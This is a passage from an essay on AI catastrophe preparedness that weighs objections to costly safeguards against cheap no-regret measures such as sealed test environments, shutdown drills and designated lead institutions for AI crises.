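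Others think preparation can easily become excessive. Safeguards use computing power and staff that could go towards better medicines or cheaper services, and delays also harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development based on unreliable probabilities, partly because such rules could concentrate power and leave society less resilient. In about a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing existential risk was zero. The computer repairs for the year 2000 also show that institutions sometimes spend heavily on problems they could have fixed as they appeared.

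These objections are strongest against long pauses and bans, which have serious drawbacks and make sense only if the risk is fairly high or the measures work very well. They are much weaker against sealing test environments, practising emergency shutdowns or improving computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, a standard close to the pilot's no-regret rule.

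The criticism that preparation has been slow is most convincing for these cheaper measures. The pilot's team recommends choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied governments. During the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and Covid-19, officials built such networks after the emergency had begun. Setting them up beforehand would cost little, and a government could start without deciding whether the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.
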